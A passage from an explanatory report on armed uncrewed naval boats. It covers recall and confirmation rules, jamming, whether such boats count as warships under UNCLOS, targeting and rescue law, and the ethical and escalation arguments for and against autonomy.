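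| Carry on, but enter the last two kilometres only after a new confirmation | Stop at the two-kilometre line at about 14:06 | All six stop at the line |

The confirmation rule looks like the best of the three for this case. It protects the crew even though the recall never reaches E and F, and it gives the link another three minutes to recover before the boats have to stop. If E and F came out from behind the headland at 14:05, they would receive the recall and turn back, though if there had been no surrender they could instead receive the confirmation and carry on.

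A boat needs about 1 minute 50 seconds to cover the last two kilometres, and if the ship surrendered in that time, calling off the attack would still depend on the link. Moving the stopping line closer to the target would shorten this time but leave stopped, explosive-carrying boats nearer to people. The boats would also need a reliable estimate of their distance from the ship to stop in the right place.

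Until E and F acknowledge the recall, the commander has to assume they may still attack, and must therefore warn the ship's crew and keep rescuers away from the two boats' likely path. Meanwhile, A, B, C and D repeat the recall in case E or F comes within range.

### Stopping a boat does not disarm it

An order to "stop" can mean three things. Stopping a boat halts its engine, but the boat may still have a valid approval to attack and a live warhead. Cancelling an attack withdraws the approval, but the boat may keep moving and hit something. Disarming a weapon prevents it from firing or detonating as designed, but the boat could still ram another vessel and its explosives could still endanger whoever recovers it. The boat at Ünye had stopped on a beach with its warhead still live. A 1907 treaty already requires drifting mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them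 loses control of them.

A commander calling off an attack by one-way boats needs each boat to report that it has cancelled its approval, stopped or turned away, and made its warhead safe. Confirming receipt of the order is not enough, because a damaged boat might receive the order and fail to carry it out.

Acknowledgement matters more as a group grows. If each boat has an independent 90% chance of receiving an order, all six will receive it only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Sending the order three times would raise this to about 99%, but only if the failures were independent. A boat behind a headland could miss all three. A boat that doesn't reply may still have obeyed, and its reply may have been lost. Repeating a stop order is then harmless, but repeating an approval might cause a second attack.

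The 2014 trial had a separate safeguard for boats that malfunctioned. According to De Luce's report for the news agency AFP, Brizzolara said that two separate communications links could halt them. This is useful when a boat's software fails but a link still works, because the boat would not stop automatically as it would after losing communications. If each link failed 10% of the time, and the failures were independent, both would fail together 1% of the time. The published description does not cover whether the links used different frequencies, antennas or power supplies, so a single jammer or electrical fault might have disabled both. The boats fired no weapons in the trial, so it provides no evidence about disarming one.

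### What jamming can achieve

If boats cannot attack without a working link, an enemy can stop them from attacking by jamming it. This is a serious weakness for boats that escort a ship, because an attacker is likely to jam their radios just as the attack begins, when the sailors they protect need them most. Navies therefore have good reason to want boats that can keep working without a link, especially as the Constanța case suggests that losing boats to electronic warfare is a normal risk in the Black Sea.

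If boats can attack without a link, jamming no longer stops them, but it does prevent a supervisor from vetoing the attack. An ordinary satellite outage has the same effect. A ship's crew who jam an approaching boat might therefore cut off the only person who could call it back if they surrender. Supporters of independent boats can reply that a person approved the attack before launch, but that argument is stronger when the target is a dock than when it is a ship.

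The way a group coordinates presents a similar choice, because the decentralised swarms that best resist jamming are also, as Verbruggen notes, less predictable.

More links, relays and antennas make both problems rarer, but they cannot guarantee a connection. Navies can also separate the functions that need a connection from those that don't. Escort boats that lose their link could still follow the ship, watch for intruders and move into an intruder's path, while their weapons stay locked. The boats would keep much of their value, but they would not stop an attacker who kept coming. A navy that wants them to fire in that situation has to accept, before they sail, that nobody may be able to stop them from firing at the wrong vessel.

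## What the law of the sea and of naval warfare requires

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) sets out the rights of ships, while older treaties and custom limit how navies may fight. Governments wrote most of these rules for ships with people aboard. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether an armed uncrewed boat is a warship or a weapon, but its users must follow the rules on attacks either way.

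The United States has not joined UNCLOS, but it accepts most of the treaty, including the definition of a warship, as binding custom.

### The definition of a warship

Under Article 29 of UNCLOS, a warship is a ship that:

- belongs to a country's armed forces
- carries external marks showing its nationality
- is under the command of a commissioned officer whose name is on the official service list
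- is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

A USV can meet the first two requirements. International law has no single definition of a ship, but the definitions in use do not require people aboard, according to *From technology to law*, a legal study of sea drones. *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* (Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United Kingdom registered 23 uncrewed craft as vessels in 2021 alone. A USV can also fly a naval flag. Each boat in a group of twenty would be a separate ship, so each would need its own marks.

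The third requirement, command by a commissioned officer, is harder to meet. *From technology to law* accepts that an officer ashore can command a boat while a person is in or on the loop. It argues that once the person is out of the loop, only software is in command, and software cannot hold an officer's commission. By contrast, the second edition of *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, a guide from the U.S. Naval War College, accepts that an officer can command a vessel that operates independently of human decisions, according to the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025). The disagreement is over what "command" means. A captain who is asleep still commands the ship, which supports the manual's view, but a human officer under military discipline is on watch during that time.

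The fourth requirement, a disciplined crew, causes the most trouble because a USV has no crew aboard. It dates from the abolition in 1856 of privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to attack enemy trade. A 1907 treaty on converting merchant ships into warships required a disciplined crew so that governments could not revive privateering under another name. UNCLOS later adopted the wording.

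Even remote operators must belong to the armed forces to count as a warship's crew. A boat operated only by a manufacturer's staff would not qualify as a warship. Two of the US Navy's prototype USVs, Ranger and Mariner, reportedly sailed in 2023 with a civilian captain aboard who could press a red button to take over. Cheema and Sarandinaki (2024), in *The Warship's Remote Operator*, point out that a civilian captain could make such a vessel an auxiliary, a naval support ship that may refuel warships but not attack.

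### What depends on the answer

| Question | If the boat is a warship | If the boat is a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| May another country board or seize it in peacetime? | No, because warships have immunity | Its status gives no immunity, but it may have immunity as government property |
| May it pass through another country's coastal waters? | Yes, if the passage is "innocent", meaning that it does not threaten the country's peace or security | No, and its presence may violate the country's sovereignty |
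| What may it do in war? | Attack, stop and search merchant ships, and enforce a blockade | Its owner may attack with it, as with a torpedo |
| What if another country attacks it in peacetime? | This may count as an armed attack, which allows self-defence | This may be an unlawful use of force, but not an armed attack in itself |

Immunity depends less than other legal rights on whether a vessel counts as a warship. In 2016 the Chinese navy seized an underwater drone that a US government ship was recovering in the South China Sea. In *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, Nasu and Letts (2020) conclude that China had no right to keep the drone, however it was classified, because it belonged to the US government.

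Passage through coastal waters is more contentious. Some countries already want advance notice before a crewed warship enters theirs. Nasu and Letts warn that if a naval power declares its armed drones to be warships, more countries might impose such conditions, which would also restrict crewed warships. A coastal state could also decide that the mere presence of a boat able to attack by itself is a threat.

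A USV could make little use of the right to stop and search merchant ships, because it has no crew to inspect their cargo or read their papers.

### A warship under a remote commander

The 2022 edition of the US Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations does not require a warship's commander or crew to be aboard. The Navy's most senior officer can designate a USV as a warship if an officer commands it and a military crew operates it remotely, according to the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022).

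Cheema and Sarandinaki, two Navy lawyers writing in a personal capacity, defend this reading by the rule's purpose. They argue that governments required a commander and crew so that a state would control each armed ship and answer for its actions, and that an officer ashore can serve that purpose. Nasu and Letts, who do not take sides, say there is no evidence that the drafters of 1907 meant to exclude uncrewed vessels, because the drafters had only crewed ships in mind.

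On this view, one officer could perhaps command twenty boats. In 2023 a working group at the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, proposed that one captain may be responsible for several uncrewed ships if the captain can always intervene. The proposal concerned commercial shipping and was not binding. Article 29 doesn't limit how many ships an officer may command or how many a remote crew may operate. An officer could therefore formally command twenty boats but have time to make decisions about only two.

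### No crew, no warship

*From technology to law* argues that "manned by a crew" means people physically aboard, so a fully uncrewed boat can't be a warship however closely somebody ashore controls it. In *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (2017), Schmitt and Goddard also thought warship status unlikely, but they did not think that lacking it would necessarily make using the boats unlawful.

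This is the most natural reading of the words, but the history supports it less well. Privateers had crews aboard but lacked military discipline, which a remote crew can have. The reading also has an odd result, because the study accepts that a few sailors aboard only to work the guns could make a boat a warship, even if someone ashore did everything else.

An officer commands the unit that operates the twenty boats and is answerable for how it uses them, even if the boats are not warships and so have no commander in the sense of Article 29.

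### A weapon, or an extension of another ship

According to the Newport Manual, the remotely controlled, explosive-carrying boats that Russia and Ukraine have used are weapons, although other uncrewed vessels can be warships. Nasu and Letts similarly think a boat designed for a single use would probably count as a torpedo, while a recoverable one would not. *From technology to law* argues against such distinctions because Article 29 does not mention whether a ship is expendable, and because they could let states classify their boats however they like.

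If the manual is right, boats in the same group could have different legal status. A missile boat that returns to port might count as a warship, while the one-way attack boat beside it counts as a weapon. Only the missile boat might then have the right to pass through a strait's coastal waters.

Under the US handbook, a boat may also fight without being designated a warship if a warship launches it, because the boat then acts as an extension of that warship. If one ship launches all twenty boats and keeps control of them, its captain commands them. It is less clear who commands them if two ships launch ten each and the boats exchange jobs, or if a control station ashore takes over. When the Cooperstown launched its drones against the USS Simpson, people ashore mainly commanded the exercise.

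None of the three positions has prevailed. Nasu and Letts explain that customary law would settle the question only if state practice became widespread and virtually uniform, and so far it is neither. Australia classifies uncrewed craft as "naval vessels", a broader category than warships, and Ukraine does not appear to have registered its attack boats as ships. A navy at war would be worst off if its boat counted as a ship but not as a warship. Nasu and Letts conclude that such a boat could use force only in self-defence, unless a warship launched it and kept enough control over it.

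### Choosing what to attack

Three rules govern attacks whatever the boat's status. Distinction requires attackers to attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to check the target and take steps to reduce that harm. For attacks from the sea on land targets, such as the one on Bandar Abbas, the main treaty text is a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not joined. For attacks on ships, lawyers rely mostly on custom, as set out by experts in the 1995 San Remo Manual.

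Distinction is difficult at sea. In *Waging warfare at sea* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns of a high risk of mistaking civilians for military targets. According to Nasu and Letts, an attacker may strike an enemy merchant ship only if it contributes effectively to military action, refuses an order to stop, or actively resists search or capture. Hospital ships and small coastal fishing boats have special protection.

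Nasu and Letts conclude that using armed boats in a shipping lane would be unlawful if the boats could not direct their attacks only at military targets. The law doesn't set a permitted error rate, but an order to attack after every alarm would be very hard to defend in the earlier example, where only about 28% of alarms were correct.

Proportionality requires someone to assess the attack as a whole. Suppose six one-way attack boats approach an enemy ship that has a ferry nearby, and each boat has an independent 10% chance of hitting the ferry. A commander who assessed each boat separately might accept that risk six times, but the chance that at least one boat hits the ferry is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If three boats are enough to sink the ship, sending the other three increases the danger to the ferry for little military gain.

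Task-allocation software can add to the danger without anyone noticing if its bids measure only travel time and not the risk to the ferry, as in the auction example.

The Newport Manual notes that proportionality works differently at sea than on land. This is partly because naval warfare, as Nasu and Letts describe it, mainly targets ships and equipment, not individuals. But the ferry in the example is a civilian vessel, so the danger to its passengers still counts in the proportionality assessment.

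### When the facts change

The San Remo Manual requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack as soon as it becomes apparent that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The 1977 treaty also requires this if the target turns out not to be military.

In a group of boats, it can be unclear to whom a fact must be "apparent". One boat's camera might show a fishing boat alongside the target while the commander's display shows only a warship. The legal duty falls on people, so the commander may not have broken it by failing to act on an image they never received. But precautions also include making reasonable efforts to gather information, and a navy that chose software that does not pass on such images would struggle to claim it had made those efforts.

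The duty to cancel raises a similar question about the two boats that passed behind a headland before their commander recalled the group. The law requires only what is practically possible, so firing a shell is not unlawful just because nobody can recall it. But the duty to take precautions also covers the choice of weapon, and a boat that takes eight minutes to arrive leaves far more time than a shell does for a crew to surrender or a ferry to appear. A commander who could have used boats that stop and wait for confirmation would find it harder to justify sending boats that nobody could recall.

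### The 1907 treaty on mines and torpedoes

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both sides laid large numbers of mines, which endangered merchant ships. Governments responded in 1907 with Hague Convention VIII. It has different rules for three kinds of weapon:

| Weapon | When it must become harmless |
|---|---|
| Contact mine without an anchor | Within one hour after the person who laid it loses control of it |
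| Anchored contact mine | As soon as it breaks loose |
| Torpedo | When it has missed its target |

A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it. The treaty does not mention boats or define mines or torpedoes. Its basic principles now apply as customary law to newer types of mine, but nobody has shown that this custom also covers armed boats. Nasu and Letts think the torpedo rule might apply to single-use boats, while *From technology to law* uses the treaty only as an analogy and proposes new rules based on it. Treating the treaty as an analogy is safer, at least until states agree that these boats are torpedoes.

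Under the proposed rules, an uncrewed boat would have to make itself harmless within an hour after its operator loses control or oversight, and a one-way attack boat would have to do so after missing its target. The boat that drifted into Constanța would have broken the one-hour rule, because it exploded more than four hours after somebody first reported it.

An hour is short enough for a drifting mine, but a boat with its engine running could travel much further in that time, so a rule for armed boats would also have to require them to stop, or to disarm much sooner.

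The rule that a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed is hard to apply to a boat that can turn round and try again. Nasu and Letts point out that it is unclear when a self-guiding craft has missed. A time limit on the commander's approval would settle this, because the attack would end when the approval lapsed.

It is also harder to say when control has been lost over a group of boats. The treaty refers to control by the person who laid the mine. By analogy, contact with another uncrewed boat would count as control only if that boat could relay a person's orders. Two boats cut off from their operator behind a headland would not meet that test, even if they were still exchanging messages and their software was working perfectly.

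### Surrendering to an empty boat

The law forbids attacks on people who have surrendered. At sea, a crew might signal surrender by lowering their flag, stopping the engines or taking to the lifeboats, but there is no single agreed signal. Recognition software, or a person watching the uncrewed boat's camera, would have to notice these signs. A ship might also stop because it has broken down, so the software could not rely on movement alone.

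The US Law of War Manual says that a surrender must be genuine, clear and unconditional, and that the other side must be able to accept it. A boat with nobody aboard can't take prisoners or secure a captured ship. If that made surrender to it impossible, a crew facing only uncrewed boats could never save themselves by giving up. It would be more humane for the operator to accept the surrender by radio and keep the boats at a distance until a crewed ship arrived. The boats would need a way to hear the crew and a working link to the operator.

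### Rescue and the Corsair

After a battle at sea, Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention requires the warring parties to take "all possible measures" to find and collect the shipwrecked and wounded, including enemies. In peacetime, UNCLOS and other treaties require ships' captains to help people in distress if they can do so without seriously endangering the ship or those aboard. To fulfil this duty, a foreign vessel may even enter a country's coastal waters without permission, according to Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers*.

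The wartime duty to help survivors falls on the warring parties, not on each boat. If a country sinks a ship using only one-way attack boats, those boats are destroyed and cannot help, but the country must still do what it can, which might mean sending another vessel or telling nearby ships where to look. *Naval robots and rescue* (2019) argues for also requiring uncrewed systems designed for war at sea to be able to contribute to rescues.

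States disagree about whether the peacetime duty to help people in distress at sea applies to uncrewed vessels. Fletcher and colleagues report that the United States and eleven other countries said in a survey that it does. Others argue that an uncrewed vessel has no duty to help because it cannot. A British industry code asks operators to make their best efforts to inform the rescue authorities, and almost any boat with a camera and a working communications link could help them do so.

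A Corsair, a small USV, has rescued people at sea. At around 3 a.m. on 9 June 2026, a US Army Apache helicopter went down near the coast of Oman. The Corsair picked up the two crew members and carried them to another place on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them up, according to MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026). The rescue took about two hours. A military spokesman said commanders chose the boat because it was nearby and capable of the job.

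The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026) notes that the survivors climbed aboard by themselves. An unconscious sailor could not have done that, and nobody aboard could have given first aid. The Corsair can carry about 454 kilograms, or roughly five adults. Twenty empty Corsairs might collect a hundred people, but boats carrying explosives or missiles would have much less room.

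The rescue weakens the argument that a boat without a crew cannot help, but it does not settle what the law requires, because the boat was collecting its own side's soldiers, not enemies after a battle. A month later, US forces used three boats of the same model as one-way bombs. Shipwrecked enemies who saw a Corsair approaching could not tell whether it was there for a rescue or an attack.

### Collision rules and the look-out

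Rule 5 of the international collision rules requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times "by sight and hearing" and by other available means. Fletcher and colleagues think that cameras, radar and microphones, with a remote operator as look-out, might satisfy the rule. They expect courts to hold the operator to the same standard as a sailor on the bridge, and cite the legal principle that relying too heavily on technology is poor seamanship.

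The look-out rule applies to every vessel, so a group of twenty boats needs twenty proper look-outs. One operator cannot watch twenty sets of cameras at once, so software would have to do most of the looking and alert the operator in time to act. The crews of other vessels cannot be expected to know that the boats belong together, or that the closest one is about to switch tasks and turn.

The rules define a vessel as a craft that can serve as transport on water, and Nasu and Letts question whether this covers a drone that can only carry sensors. Cheema and Sarandinaki mention a concern that developers might design craft to avoid counting as vessels. Armed boats would have a weak case for an exemption on these grounds, because they carry weapons and some have now carried people.

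Fletcher and colleagues suggest that an uncrewed boat that has lost contact is probably no more dangerous than a crewed vessel with the same fault. This seems optimistic, because a crew can repair an engine, wave a light or warn other ships by radio.

### Who answers for an unlawful attack

Suppose the software on a group of uncrewed boats mislabels a fishing boat as a warship, and the group sinks it. The people and organisations whose decisions led to the attack may be held responsible in different ways.

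| Who | What they decided | How they may have to answer | What a group of boats complicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | The target or class of targets, the area and the limits | Military discipline, or prosecution for ordering an unlawful attack | The commander may never have seen the vessel that the boats attacked |
| Operator | Whether to approve, veto or call off the attack | Military discipline, or prosecution for the operator's own actions | Several decisions may have arrived at once |
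| Developer | How the software labels vessels and assigns jobs | Mainly through contracts and national law | One company's boat may run another company's software |
| State | Whether to buy, test and use the boats | A duty to repair the harm if its forces broke international law | Boats from several countries may exchange jobs |

Cheema and Sarandinaki argue that a person is always responsible, because people built the boat, set its limits and launched it. They also hold the remote operator responsible, however slight her control. This works better for deciding who is in charge than for deciding guilt, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and an operator who approved an attack based on a convincing but false label may have had neither.

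Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates. But software cannot commit a crime, so this rule does not easily cover a commander whose boats attacked the wrong target. A prosecutor would have to examine the commander's own decisions, such as sending the boats into a busy strait despite knowing how often they misidentified vessels.

The state's responsibility does not depend on finding a guilty individual. Before using a new weapon, countries that have joined the 1977 treaty must also review whether it can be used lawfully. Like sea trials, these reviews would have to cover the group as well as each boat, and be repeated when somebody adds an attack behaviour.

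Even a clear division of responsibility helps little if nobody can establish what happened. A court would need to know what the commander approved, what the operator saw and which boat's software supplied the label, but a one-way attack boat may have destroyed the evidence it carried.

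## Arguments for and against arming the boats

Most arguments for armed uncrewed boats are about keeping sailors out of danger, while most arguments against them are about letting software choose what to attack. Both sides can be right, because a navy could use boats with no crew and still require a person to approve every attack.

### Sparing sailors

Sailors who abandon ship after an attack may end up in freezing water, thousands of miles from land. Sparrow and Lucas (2016) write in *When Robots Rule the Waves?* that taking crews off submarines wherever possible is arguably a moral duty. The same reasoning applies to surface boats on dangerous missions. A commander who could send an empty boat into a defended harbour would need a very good reason to send twenty sailors instead.

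The best reply to the argument that uncrewed boats keep sailors safe is that they may shift the danger to other people. If leaders order attacks that they would never have risked a crew on, the sailors are safer but the people attacked are in more danger. This reply is weak when the mission would go ahead anyway. Ukraine's mostly remote-controlled boats also show that a navy can protect its sailors without letting software choose targets.

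### Stopping many small attackers

The attack on the USS Cole was an early motive for the US Navy's swarm trials. The case for armed escorts is even stronger against many attackers than against one. Suppose twelve explosive boats approach a warship at 40 knots and its sensors detect them 5 nautical miles away. They will arrive in seven and a half minutes. In that time, a supervisor who needs 90 seconds to judge each vessel can judge only five.

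An opponent of autonomy can answer that a human may need to make only one decision about twelve boats racing towards a warship. Finding a few attackers among fishing boats is much harder, but software is also more likely to make mistakes there. Sparrow and Lucas mention a rule that would protect bystanders by letting autonomous boats attack only vessels that are firing. Under that rule, autonomous boats could not have defended the Cole, because an explosive boat attacks without firing. The published trials do not resolve the disagreement, because the boats in them faced only one or two intruders at a time.

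### Room to hold fire

An uncrewed boat can hold its fire until another vessel attacks, whereas a captain who waits to identify an approaching vessel risks the crew's lives. In the earlier example, a classifier flagged about four hostile vessels and ten harmless ones. If the boats held their fire and each hostile vessel destroyed one of them, the group would lose about four boats but spare the ten harmless vessels and everyone aboard them.

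Sparrow and Lucas argue that uncrewed vessels should have to do more than crewed ones to identify a target, even if that reveals their position. Attackers must take all feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on the danger to their own people, which is lower when a vessel has no crew. The most demanding version of this argument would require uncrewed vessels to wait for a person to authorise an attack, which would make fully autonomous attacks unethical.

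Sparrow and Lucas also give two replies. It may be unreasonable to call a precaution feasible if it would probably destroy the boat, and losing the boat could endanger friendly forces who rely on it. The second reply is stronger, because an escort that waits too long exposes the ship behind it, but it does not apply to a boat patrolling alone. An empty boat can take more time, which is a good reason to arm boats only with a human in the loop, at least where nobody's life depends on a faster response.

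### Endurance, cost and accuracy

Uncrewed boats do not have to return to port to rest their crews, and they can be cheaper than crewed ones. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports that a Predator drone costs just over $4 million, while a crewed reconnaissance plane with similar abilities costs $17 million. It also cites researchers who point out that the price of the aircraft leaves out the support staff and infrastructure that drones need. Uncrewed boats likewise need technicians, operators and communications. Even if the saving is large after these expenses, it is a reason to remove the crew but not the person who approves attacks, because a boat that can patrol for months can usually wait a few minutes for an answer.

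The argument most relevant to autonomy is that software might make fewer mistakes than people. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, warns in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that well-intentioned restrictions are likely to put more lives at risk. Lucas thinks machines could become better than people at weighing military advantage against deaths, while Sparrow expects them to remain unable to do this for the foreseeable future.

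They do agree that software has an easier job at sea than on land, because there are fewer vessels and because radar and sonar distinguish military from civilian ones fairly well. But they list four hard cases: neutral warships, ships that have surrendered, ships too badly damaged to fight, and merchant ships that may be carrying troops. Navies have not published error rates, so Deptula's claim remains a prediction. If independent tests showed that software killed fewer civilians than sailors did, it would be hard to justify rejecting it on grounds of accuracy.

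### The attack on the MKD Vyom

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, an explosion in the engine room of the tanker MKD Vyom killed Dixit Amritlal Solanki, a 32-year-old Indian seafarer. The ship was about 52 nautical miles off Muscat, Oman. The crew fought the fire for hours with extinguishers, sand and buckets of seawater, until a second blaze forced them to abandon ship and leave his body behind. Airwars (2026), an organisation that documents civilian deaths in war, has collected the accounts of the attack.

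Reports differ over what hit the tanker. Oman's Maritime Security Centre blamed an unmanned boat, according to Oman Observer's *Oil tanker attacked off Muscat coast, one crew member killed* (2026). UKMTO (2026), a British naval office that warns merchant ships of danger, first reported an "unknown projectile" and then said it had received confirmation of a USV attack. The War Zone (2026) reports that V.Ships Asia, which it calls the tanker's owner, spoke of a "suspected projectile". Riviera Maritime Media's *Salvors seek port of refuge for projectile struck product tanker* (2026) calls the company the tanker's manager. In May, the Guardian still called the event a suspected missile attack.

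A boat is the more likely explanation, because UKMTO changed its assessment as more information arrived. However, UKMTO identifies its source only as "military authorities", which could include Oman's, so the two official reports may not be independent. Ambrey, a maritime security company, told The War Zone that the boat was Iranian.

None of these accounts establishes whether a person steered the boat or software chose the tanker. If a person chose the tanker, a rule requiring human approval would not have saved Solanki. His death is good evidence that explosive boats endanger merchant crews. However, neither his death, the explosion in Constanța, nor the capsized support boat off California is evidence of harm from autonomy.

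Armed autonomous vessels could also disrupt shipping without attacking it. Sparrow and Lucas worry that merchant ships might stay in port if such vessels were known to be nearby, even if the real risk were tiny. They also describe a counterexample, an American mine called CAPTOR that detects submarines and launches a torpedo at them without human approval. Navies have used versions of it since 1979 without much outcry. But CAPTOR stays in one place and targets submarines, so surface ships have less to fear from it. The War Zone reported that traffic through the Strait of Hormuz fell by almost 85% at the start of the war. This shows how quickly fear can reduce traffic, though crews there also faced missiles and Iranian threats to set ships on fire.

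### Dignity when the target is a ship

Many campaigners believe that a machine should never decide whether a person dies. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the director of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, warned that autonomous weapons could "undermine human dignity". On this view, anyone who kills must at least recognise that a human life is at stake. Software that matches a hull to a stored description cannot recognise this, even when the match is correct, so making it more accurate does not answer the objection.

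Defenders of the boats can reply that sailors have long fired on ships without seeing the people inside. A torpedo kills everyone in a compartment, whoever they are, and its victims are no better off because a person launched it. This is a serious reply, but it doesn't address who decides to attack. An officer who launches a torpedo has decided to attack that particular ship, knowing that people are aboard. Nobody makes that decision if software picks the ship from a permitted class.

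The objection does not apply when both sides' boats are empty, as in the battle that Ukraine announced in September 2026, provided that the attackers know nobody is aboard. It does apply when the target has a crew. Sparrow and Lucas point out that it is rarely possible to attack some of the people on a ship without risking the lives of all of them. An autonomous boat that "only targets ships" could therefore kill two hundred people in one attack.

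How much it matters that the target is a ship rather than a person depends on why autonomous killing is wrong. If the objection is to software sorting individual people by their looks or behaviour, attacks on ships mostly avoid it. If the objection is that people die without anyone having decided to kill them, a crewed ship is as troubling a target as a soldier, and perhaps more so. The second objection seems closer to what campaigners mean by dignity, but it would also count against CAPTOR, since the submarines it targets have crews too.

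Lawyers usually weigh only harm to civilians against military advantage, but Sparrow and Lucas think the ethical calculation should also include harm to enemy combatants. Suppose an enemy warship with 150 people aboard is drifting without power and can no longer fight. A person might see that sinking it would bring almost no military advantage, but software that recognises only the type of hull would still treat it as a target.

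### The responsibility gap

Suppose a group of boats sinks a ferry that its software mistook for a warship. The commander used an approved system as instructed, the operator saw no sign of a mistake, and the developer had warned the navy that the software sometimes fails. Each may have behaved reasonably, so none seems to deserve blame in proportion to the deaths, and blaming or punishing software would be pointless. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The gap can remain even if a state owes compensation or a court finds somebody legally liable.

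Cooperation between boats widens the gap in responsibility. If they attack a ferry by mistake, one boat may have mislabelled it, a second may have won the auction for the job, and a third may have carried the explosives. A different result at any of those steps could have saved the ferry, yet different people may have written, tested and approved each one.

But people can deserve blame for decisions they made much earlier, such as letting the boats attack after every alarm despite knowing that most alarms are false. Responsibility is also shared on crewed warships, where, as Sparrow and Lucas note, so many people work together that it is often impossible to separate the captain's intentions from the crew's. Navies deal with this by holding the captain answerable.

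The comparison is limited because a captain can question a lookout and hear the doubt in the answer. Whether it is fair to blame a boat commander in the same way depends on what the commander could have known and changed. Blame is fairer if the commander approved an attack on one vessel after seeing good evidence than if the commander approved attacks on a class of vessels for the whole day. None of the boat attacks described so far is a confirmed case of software choosing the wrong vessel, so both sides are arguing from hypothetical examples.

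### Whether leaders would use force more readily

Leaders who can attack without risking their own sailors face less opposition at home. Lin-Greenberg cites research finding that US presidents, national security officials and the American public are more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft. Uncrewed boats could have the same effect. Sparrow and Lucas think coastal states have more reason to be suspicious of uncrewed vessels, because a rival will send them to places where it would not risk a crew.

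The best reply is that losing an uncrewed machine also provokes less anger. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg tested this idea by randomly assigning 28 people with military experience to seven teams. In the scenario, a fictional country had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft, and each team had 30 minutes to plan a response. Four teams had lost a drone, and the other three had lost a plane and its crew of four. The scenario was otherwise the same for all teams.

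| What the teams proposed or discussed | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed plane lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes in retaliation | 0 | 3 |
| A wish to punish the attacker | 0 | 2 |
| Worry about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worry about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

If three of the teams would have chosen strikes whether they lost a crewed plane or a drone, random assignment would have given exactly those three the crewed plane only once in 35 times, so the result is unlikely to be luck despite the small number of games. The drone teams also worried about looking weak, which Lin-Greenberg had not expected, but they chose milder responses such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and a show of force.

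The game has two important limits as evidence about armed boats. The teams responded to a single incident and had no live opponent, so the game could not show a crisis building over several rounds. It also tested responses to the destruction of an uncrewed machine, so it gives no evidence that a country would show restraint after an uncrewed boat killed the crew of one of its ships.

Lin-Greenberg argues that uncrewed systems lead to more frequent but generally less intense conflicts, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*. Whether that is an improvement depends on the size of each effect, and nobody has measured either one for boats. If uncrewed boats tripled the number of clashes and halved the chance that each one escalated, for example, there would be one and a half times as many escalations as before.

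### Defending an empty boat

Under the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence if it suffers an "armed attack". The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, asks whether this right extends to an uncrewed warship, and whether the ship's country can invoke it when nobody has died, but leaves both questions open.

The case for allowing self-defence is that an attack on a naval vessel is an attack on the state that owns it, even if nobody is hurt. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice did not rule out that the mining of a single military vessel could be enough to justify self-defence. However, sinking a small, cheap boat may look more like damage to property than an armed attack, especially if the boat counts as a weapon rather than a warship.

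Even if a navy has the right to defend an uncrewed boat with force, that force must be necessary and proportionate. The navy could jam the attackers, move the boat away or accept its loss, so killing a crew to save an empty boat would be very hard to justify. Force is easier to justify if the boat is escorting a crewed ship, because its destruction may be the start of an attack on the people aboard that ship.

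If a state always accepts the loss of its boats, a rival could destroy them one after another at little risk. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that a state could respond more strongly to repeated attacks, particularly if it has few drones. In late 2026, losing one medium USV would have cut the US Navy's fleet of them by a quarter.

Uncrewed boats may also be worse at deterring attacks. According to CIMSEC, a maritime security website, states sometimes station troops in harm's way to show that they are willing to fight. An uncrewed boat is a weaker sign of this because its owner can more easily accept losing it.

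### When two automated groups meet

Suppose two rival groups of six boats are patrolling the same strait, and each follows a simple rule: send one boat more than the other side has sent. One group sends a single boat to inspect a contact. The other group responds with two, the first with three, and so on. If each response takes ten seconds, all twelve boats will be facing each other after a minute, before a supervisor could finish making one 90-second decision. Neither side's software has malfunctioned, and testing one group alone would not reveal the problem.

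CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes some analysts' fear that such exchanges could end in a "flash war". A game run by RAND, an American research organisation, and reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) provides some evidence for this. The speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their systems, a setting that affects safety. RAND calls the study exploratory, and a game can show that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is.

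People escalate crises too, and software does not panic or seek revenge. Designers could also choose a rule that escalates less. If either group in the example had to wait for a person's approval before sending more boats, the cycle would stop, whatever rule the other followed. This may help explain the conclusion of another tabletop game, on American and Chinese uncrewed craft, run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution. Its expert players favoured safety rules even if China did not agree to them, according to Breaking Defense (2024).

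### The spread of armed boats

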